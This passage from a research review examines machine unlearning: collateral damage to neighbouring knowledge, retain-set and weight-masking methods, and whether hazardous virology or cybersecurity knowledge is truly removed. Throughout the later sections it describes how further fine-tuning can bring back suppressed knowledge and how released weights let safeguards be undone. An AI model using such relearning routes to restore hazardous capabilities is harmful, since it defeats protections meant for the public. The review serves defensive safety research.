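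At comparable levels of forgetting, the similarly worded questions lost the most under all four unlearning methods, and questions close in both wording and subject lost even more. Questions about other writers and about connected people lost about equally. The same thing happened with TOFU's invented authors, and it fits the earlier example in which a model that had forgotten Newton's birth details also lost Hinton's.

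Similarly worded questions usually ask for the same kind of fact, so the wording alone may not explain the damage. When Chang and Lee paraphrased the questions, the similarly worded group still lost more than the others, which suggests that part of the damage depends on the kind of fact, such as a date of birth, rather than on the wording.

This is compatible with the decay that Su and colleagues found. Their passages all came from Wikipedia and were similar in style, so they varied mainly in subject. Chang and Lee's short questions, built on a few templates, varied much more in form. A retain set should probably include both harmless text on the nearest subjects and text on any subject in the same format as the forget set.

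Chang and Lee's results on retain sets support the second half of that. Using similarly worded questions as the retain set protected other such questions better than the alternatives did. The average advantage was 14.7 percentage points when the retain term trained on correct answers and 7.35 when it matched the original model's outputs. Similarly worded questions were also about as good as the alternatives, or better, at protecting knowledge about other writers and connected people.

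All of this concerns facts about people. A retain set similar to the forget set made RMU less effective at unlearning, and adding failed questions to the retain set did little to repair the damage from LLMU. Protecting closely related knowledge can therefore weaken forgetting, by an amount that varies between methods.

### Methods that protect close neighbours

Several methods from 2026 build this protection into training. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) uses a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) to find the ten facts most closely related to each target, then adds the model's error on those ten to the NPO loss. On Mistral-7B, it scored 0.839 for keeping facts that should stay, compared with 0.717 for NPO alone.

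KARU, a method that Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, published at the end of October, doesn't need a database. It ranks the retain examples by their distance from the forget set in the model's own representations, and draws each example with a probability proportional to

$$w=1+\beta\,\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\text{rank}}{\alpha N}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of retain examples, $\alpha$ the fraction that gets extra weight, and $\beta$ the strength of the effect. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, with $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=2$. The closest example then comes up about three times as often as any of the furthest 800, and the hundredth closest comes up twice as often.

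Xu and colleagues tested KARU on RWKU, a benchmark about real people, with Llama-3-8B. The score on neighbouring facts was 87.6 before unlearning. Without the weighted sampling, it fell to 61.6 or 65.3, depending on which of two reinforcement learning algorithms was used. With the sampling, it fell to 67.7 or 71.1, so the sampling recovered only about a quarter of the loss. The MMLU score stayed within half a point of its original 63.3 throughout.

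A stricter approach is to forbid updates that affect benign inputs. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, starts with benign questions, each the harmless counterpart of a hazardous one, and records the activations they produce at the input to a layer. A few directions account for 95% of the size of these activations; with 100 questions, they took up about 8% of the dimensions in the layers that Ronchetti edited. The method then multiplies any change to the layer's weights, $\Delta W$, by a matrix $P$ that removes those directions from the input. For an activation $h$ that lies entirely within them,

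$$\Delta W\,P\,h=0$$

so the change has no effect on it at all. These are the results for the version that uses gradient ascent:

| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

Three of the models suffered very little damage, but they also forgot very little. Granite lost most of its measurable cybersecurity knowledge, along with 20 points on MMLU. The guarantee covers only activations like those in the benign questions, and MMLU performance evidently depends on many others. Ronchetti reports that all four models still handled at least 99.8% of the held-out benign questions, but that score counts any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if it is confidently wrong.

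For image classifiers, *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025; ICML 2026) proposes a measure of over-unlearning that needs no retained data. OU@ε measures how much the model's output probabilities change for inputs near the boundary of the forgotten class. The accompanying method, Spotter, adds a training term that makes the unlearned model match the original's outputs on slightly altered images near that boundary. This could help a company that no longer has its training data, provided that the most vulnerable knowledge lies near the boundary.

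### SalUn and weight saliency

All these methods choose which data to protect. Another approach is to choose which weights to change, in the hope that the others will keep the rest of the model's knowledge intact. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, made this idea popular for image models. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the error on the forget set for every weight in the original model.
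2. Take the absolute values and use a threshold, normally their median.
3. Build a mask $m$ that is 1 for weights at or above the threshold and 0 for the rest.
4. Give each forget image a random wrong label and train on these, together with correctly labelled retain images, changing only the weights where the mask is 1.

The new weights are

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_0+m\odot\Delta$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original weights, $\Delta$ is the change that training makes, and $\odot$ multiplies weight by weight.

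Suppose a model with four weights, 1.2, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, has to forget aeroplanes, and its gradients on the aeroplane pictures are 0.9, −0.1, 0.4 and −0.6. Only the first and last gradients exceed the median absolute value of 0.5 in size, so the mask is 1, 0, 0, 1. The model is then trained with one aeroplane labelled a frog and another a truck. If this training would change the weights by −0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1, the mask allows only the first and last changes, and the new weights are 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.9.

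The first three steps don't account for the knowledge that should stay. Suppose the gradients on pictures of birds are 0.8, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.5. As explained earlier, the dot product of the aeroplane and bird gradients measures how much a small step of gradient ascent harms the model's knowledge of birds. It is 0.93 over all four weights and 1.02 over the two masked ones. The mask makes the harm slightly worse here because the weights that matter most for aeroplanes also matter most for birds. With some other gradients, the mask would reduce the harm.

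Fan and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, to compare SalUn with the same relabelling done without a mask. The forget set was a random 10% or 50% of the training images. They measured privacy with an attack that guesses whether a forgotten image was in the training data. The best score is the one closest to the retrained model's.

| Measure | Retrained | No mask | SalUn |
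| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retain accuracy, 10% forgotten | 100 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| Test accuracy, 10% forgotten | 94.3 | 92.8 | 93.9 |
| Privacy measure, 10% forgotten | 12.9 | 37.4 | 14.4 |
| Retain accuracy, 50% forgotten | 100 | 99.6 | 94.3 |
| Test accuracy, 50% forgotten | 91.7 | 91.3 | 89.3 |
| Privacy measure, 50% forgotten | 19.3 | 42.0 | 17.0 |

SalUn came closest to the retrained model on average in both cases, ahead of seven older methods. But nearly all of its advantage over unmasked relabelling came from the privacy measure. When half the data was forgotten, SalUn lost more accuracy on the retained images than the unmasked version did.

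The results on image generation are better evidence that the choice of weights matters. Fan and colleagues made Stable Diffusion forget ten kinds of object, one at a time. On average, a classifier found the forgotten object in 0.2% of the pictures generated from prompts for it, and other pictures were slightly better in quality than those from two rival methods. In a smaller diffusion model, replacing the mask with a random one produced noisy pictures and made other classes look worse.

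Later results are less encouraging. SalUn overshot badly in the image-classifier case described earlier, though it caused little collateral loss. For models that write text one token at a time, *SIMU* (2025) describes the usefulness of such methods as largely unexplored.

### Does it help to know where the knowledge is?

The WMDP paper reported an early case of this damage when Li and colleagues applied selective synaptic dampening (SSD) to Zephyr-7B. SSD finds weights that matter much more to the forget set than to other data and shrinks them. This should work well if harmful knowledge has its own weights, but the biology score fell only from 63.7 to 50.2, while MMLU fell from 58.1 to 40.7. RMU, which doesn't select individual weights, did far better on both tests. SSD may have failed because it picked the wrong weights or because shrinking them is a crude way to edit a model, so this result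 alone is weak evidence about whether harmful knowledge has its own weights.

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) separated these possibilities, using TOFU with 20 authors to forget, on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B. The researchers first used three localization methods to choose the 10% of "value vectors" most relevant to the forget set, and ran NPO on those alone. Value vectors are rows of weights in the feed-forward layers, where many researchers think models store facts. One of the three methods was WAGLE, which like SalUn scores the importance of individual weights. On both models, a random 10% gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention than any of the three methods, though on Llama it beat WAGLE by only 0.529 to 0.525.

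The three methods may simply have targeted the wrong location, so Lee and colleagues ran a test in which they chose the location themselves. They trained a model on the authors to keep, then taught it the authors to forget by changing only a random 10% of the value vectors. They then unlearned those authors by changing either the same 10% or a different random 10%. Using the true location made no significant difference across two models, four unlearning methods and two measures of the trade-off, with every p-value above 0.3. Training the model to match the internal outputs of one that had never learned the forgotten authors worked about equally well whichever region was changed.

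Lee and colleagues studied only feed-forward layers, and they had to adapt WAGLE to score whole vectors, which may have weakened it. Teaching a model facts through a fixed tenth of its value vectors also differs from ordinary training.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) give the most substantial reply in *LACUNA*. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion weights on the personal details of six groups of invented people, storing each group's details in its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They aimed to remove three groups' details and keep the rest. They then gave a simple method, gradient ascent with a retain term, the true location of the details to be removed. In the main test, on email addresses in the smaller model, it removed the targeted details about as well as SimNPO, the strongest of the ordinary methods, and did less damage to those meant to be kept.

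Boglioni and colleagues also scored how well each method targeted the right weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SimNPO scored 0.515, and two methods that limit their changes to selected components did no better. The method that was given the true location of the weights scored 0.915.

The most likely reason the true location helped here and not in the earlier experiment is that the knowledge to be kept was stored elsewhere. Lee and colleagues had trained the model on the authors to be kept by updating all the weights, including the 10% that later stored the authors to be forgotten, so an update confined to that 10% could still damage what the model knew about the others. Boglioni and colleagues stored the people to be kept in different weights, so the same kind of update largely avoided them. If this explanation is right, location helps when the two bodies of knowledge are already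 separate, which agrees with the entanglement experiment. Boglioni and colleagues also mainly compared the informed method with different algorithms, so we can't tell from that comparison how much of the benefit a random set of weights would have given.

When somebody else has already trained the model, the developer doesn't know where the hazardous virology is stored, and it probably shares weights with the harmless kind. Until localization methods do clearly better than random selection, work on the retain set seems more likely to limit the damage to neighbouring knowledge than work on localization.

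## Checking whether the knowledge is gone

A model can stop answering questions about hazardous virology while its weights still hold most of the answers. A developer who only suppresses the hazardous knowledge may make the model worse at harmless virology without removing that knowledge.

Someone could judge removal by four standards, from weakest to strongest:

1. The model no longer answers questions about the target. Passing shows that people who simply ask will not get the knowledge. It shows nothing about what the weights hold.
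2. The model's activations no longer reveal the answer. Passing rules out a model that works out the answer internally, in an easily readable form, and then fails to give it. The weights may still hold the knowledge.
3. Further training does not bring the knowledge back quickly. Passing is good evidence that little is left, but only for the kinds of training that somebody tried. "Quickly" also needs a comparison, since any model can learn a subject from scratch.
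4. The model matches one that never learned the target, both in its answers and in how fast it learns the target afterwards. This is the most that data deletion could ask for. Even such a model could still learn the subject from new text.

### How RMU does

RMU brings WMDP scores close to chance. Li and colleagues also tested it with an automated search for prompts that would get Yi-34B to answer one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search succeeded on the original model within 50 steps, but the RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500. Two questions are a very small sample, though.

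A model can also score low on a multiple-choice test for reasons other than missing knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. A model that lacked the knowledge but could still read the questions might use that shortcut. All three RMU models scored below 35%, which suggests that RMU disrupts how a model processes the questions as well as what it knows.

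The main evidence for removal comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from a layer's activations. Li and colleagues trained probes at every layer on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, so Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does more than hide the information superficially.

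A failed probe is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone than it looks, because RMU is designed to scramble the activations that the probes read. A probe could fail even if the weights still hold the knowledge. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, because it changes only three layers.

They also applied unlearning to Mistral-7B, the base model of Zephyr-7B, and then trained it on the cybersecurity forget set. Its WMDP cybersecurity score recovered. They used the initial release of their method and didn't repeat the test for biology. Training on the forget set also teaches the model the subject, so this test alone can't show whether the model recovered old knowledge or learned it again.

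*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites stronger evidence that knowledge can survive unlearning. In some studies, unlearned models regained hazardous knowledge after a little training on harmless, unrelated text. That text could not have taught them the knowledge, so the weights must have kept it. The paper also describes a later analysis that attributes a significant part of RMU's effect to noise the model adds to its own activations when processing hazardous text. This noise hides the knowledge without removing it, but the rest of the effect may be real removal.

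### Removing too much and too little

RMU can cause over-unlearning and incomplete removal at the same time. It trains only a few layers, and the changes to them disrupt harmless virology that resembles the forget set. The other layers don't change and may keep much of what they held about hazardous virology. Stronger disruption would not necessarily remove more of that knowledge.

Methods that target specific answers have a related problem. A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score $z_v$ and turns the scores into probabilities. Training can make an answer less likely by lowering its score or by raising the scores of other words, and it does not control which other words rise. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, tracked this with a quantity called free energy,

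$$E=-T\log\sum_v e^{z_v/T}$$

where $T$ is a temperature setting. $E$ is low when at least one word has a high score, which Yang and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has an answer ready. They made Llama-3.2-3B forget 10 TOFU authors with SatImp, the best earlier method they tried. The energy changed very unevenly, so that a single run overshot on some of the forgotten examples and fell short on others.

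Energy is at best an indirect sign of knowledge. Adding the same number to every score changes $E$ by that amount but leaves every probability the same, so energy can change without any change in what the model would write.

Much of the harmless virology that RMU models lose is probably also suppressed rather than erased, because RMU disrupts text about it in the same way as harmful text. This is an inference, since Li and colleagues did not test virology after further training. The nearest evidence comes from *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), where retraining models on material similar to the forget set also raised their accuracy on the retain set. Retraining may have restored suppressed knowledge, or it may only have helped with related questions, which is the paper's preferred explanation.

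If the inference is right, a developer could restore the lost virology knowledge with fairly little effort, but would probably restore the hazardous knowledge too. One of Ko and colleagues' repairs similarly brought back harmful answers.

### When suppression is enough

Li and colleagues designed RMU for companies that keep their models' weights private, so users see only the outputs. Even if customers can train a model further through the service, the company can apply unlearning again just before putting that version online. Any knowledge left in the weights then matters much less, provided that no prompt can draw it out.

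*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that, in tests on Yi-6B after gradient ascent, only further training that updated the weights reversed the forgetting; adversarial prompts and examples placed in the prompt did not.

The argument fails once a developer releases the weights. Anyone can then train the model further, and the developer can't recall the copies. Li and colleagues accept that their method does not deal with this case.

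Over-unlearning does as much harm when knowledge is suppressed as when it is erased, because a student can't use the lost virology in either case. Li and colleagues propose serving the unlearned model to ordinary users and the unrestricted one to approved users, such as virology researchers, security professionals and people who test models for dangerous behaviour. The provider would have to verify these users' identities and intentions. This would help specialists, but a first-year student who wants to know what a capsid is would probably not qualify.

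*BioTIER* (2026) makes finer distinctions. It proposes keeping a narrow set of catastrophic topics out of training data and limiting research with notable potential for misuse to access-controlled models. Under this scheme, no model should refuse questions about ordinary biology, including commonly known facts about risky subjects. Introductory virology would presumably count as ordinary biology, so the scheme still needs a method precise enough to leave it intact.

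A provider also needs a way to produce two versions. Methods like selective gradient masking confine knowledge of a subject to a small part of the weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that a developer can remove that part for the public and leave it in for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues instead suggest giving trusted users' models access to a database of dual-use knowledge.

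### The price of deeper removal

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied recovery in small image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain. In one test, a classifier had to forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Several unlearning methods lowered its accuracy on them to about 50%, close to the retrained model's. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the models further on the retain set alone, which contained none of those pictures. For some methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained model's stayed at about 50%.

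All of these models would have passed a test at the first standard. Comparing the unlearned models with the retrained one, a comparison the WMDP experiment lacked, shows that they were recovering knowledge they already had. The comparison works only with unusual pictures, because a retrained model recognises typical aeroplanes anyway.

The models that recovered less had generally moved further from their original weights. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore tried moving the weights further. One method added random noise to every weight, then repaired the model by training it on the retain set. Another maximised the distance from the original weights during training, as weight divergence regularization does. Both resisted recovery much better than earlier methods, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new test images.

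There are signs of the same trade-off in language models. Barez and colleagues (January 2025) report that methods built to resist further training lose a lot of efficiency, stability and performance on benign tasks. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) varies the strength of a term meant to make unlearning more robust. At the weakest setting, the model was very vulnerable to recovery of the removed knowledge. At ten times that strength it was more robust with no reported loss, but at a hundred times it became less accurate on unseen questions that it should still have answered. It may therefore be possible to make unlearning somewhat deeper with almost no loss of capability.

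Several newer methods look better:

- In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), retraining an unlearned model on two of five forgotten topics brought back little about the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions correctly, and 9 after five times as much retraining.
- *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes easy recovery to the fact that most methods change only the dominant patterns in a model's activations. Its own method targets the minor patterns, and it reports less recovery on WMDP with general usefulness preserved.
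- *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports slower recovery on TOFU than gradient ascent or NPO allow, though its method still falls short of retraining.

General usefulness is a weak check on neighbouring subjects, however, as RMU's MMLU scores showed.

Even deeper removal with better methods may not keep a dangerous ability from returning. Barez and colleagues argue that such abilities can emerge from combinations of harmless knowledge, so a model might rebuild what it has lost. To prevent that by unlearning alone, a developer would have to over-unlearn deliberately, removing some of the harmless knowledge as well.

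### Leaving it out of the training data

If knowledge is hard to remove, a developer can try not to teach it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from the WMDP biology forget set, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. A weaker filter, used only in the final stage, passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which restored many of them.

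The filtered models stayed resistant through training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over ten times more than earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles activations much as RMU does. The same training did not raise the filtered models' scores on biological threats at all, because they had no suppressed knowledge to recover. However, they could still use hazardous information included in the prompt, which circuit breaking made harder.

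O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and little effect on high-school and college biology. But they understandably left virology out of the benign biology test because it overlaps so much with WMDP, so they didn't measure the effect on the subject RMU damages most. Since their list included words like "pathogen", the strong filter must have removed a lot of harmless virology too.

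Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much removing knowledge of one subject harms knowledge of a closely related one. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and biology as the nearest subject to keep, in models of up to about a billion weights. Document filtering removed the fifth of the training text that was most medical, while token filtering hid individual medical words. Their own method, DETER, filters documents and also takes one step of gradient ascent on some of those removed after every 50 ordinary training steps.

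The first three columns show how much higher the largest model's error on test questions is than an unfiltered model's. The last column shows how much medical text is needed to make the model predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered one, as a multiple of the amount needed after document filtering.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Text needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
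| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 1 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 2.2 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 1.5 |
| DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 20.4 |

Filtering also causes collateral loss. Document filtering did the least damage to biology, but it also removed the least medical knowledge, and the loss in biology was about a third of the loss in medicine. Adding RMU raised the error by a further 3.42 on medicine and 0.69 on biology. Adding gradient ascent during training was far more selective, raising it by 2.82 on medicine and 0.15 on biology. In the smallest model, however, DETER did slightly more damage to biology than RMU did.

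DETER's resistance is also less impressive in absolute terms. By this measure, undoing the unlearning took about 2.1 million training tokens, roughly 0.01% of the original training. The measure is how well the model predicts medical papers, which depends on their style as well as on medical facts, so it probably recovers faster than the knowledge itself.

It is hard to tell how much of this developers use. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. It is even harder to find public evidence that a major developer has used unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from a released model.
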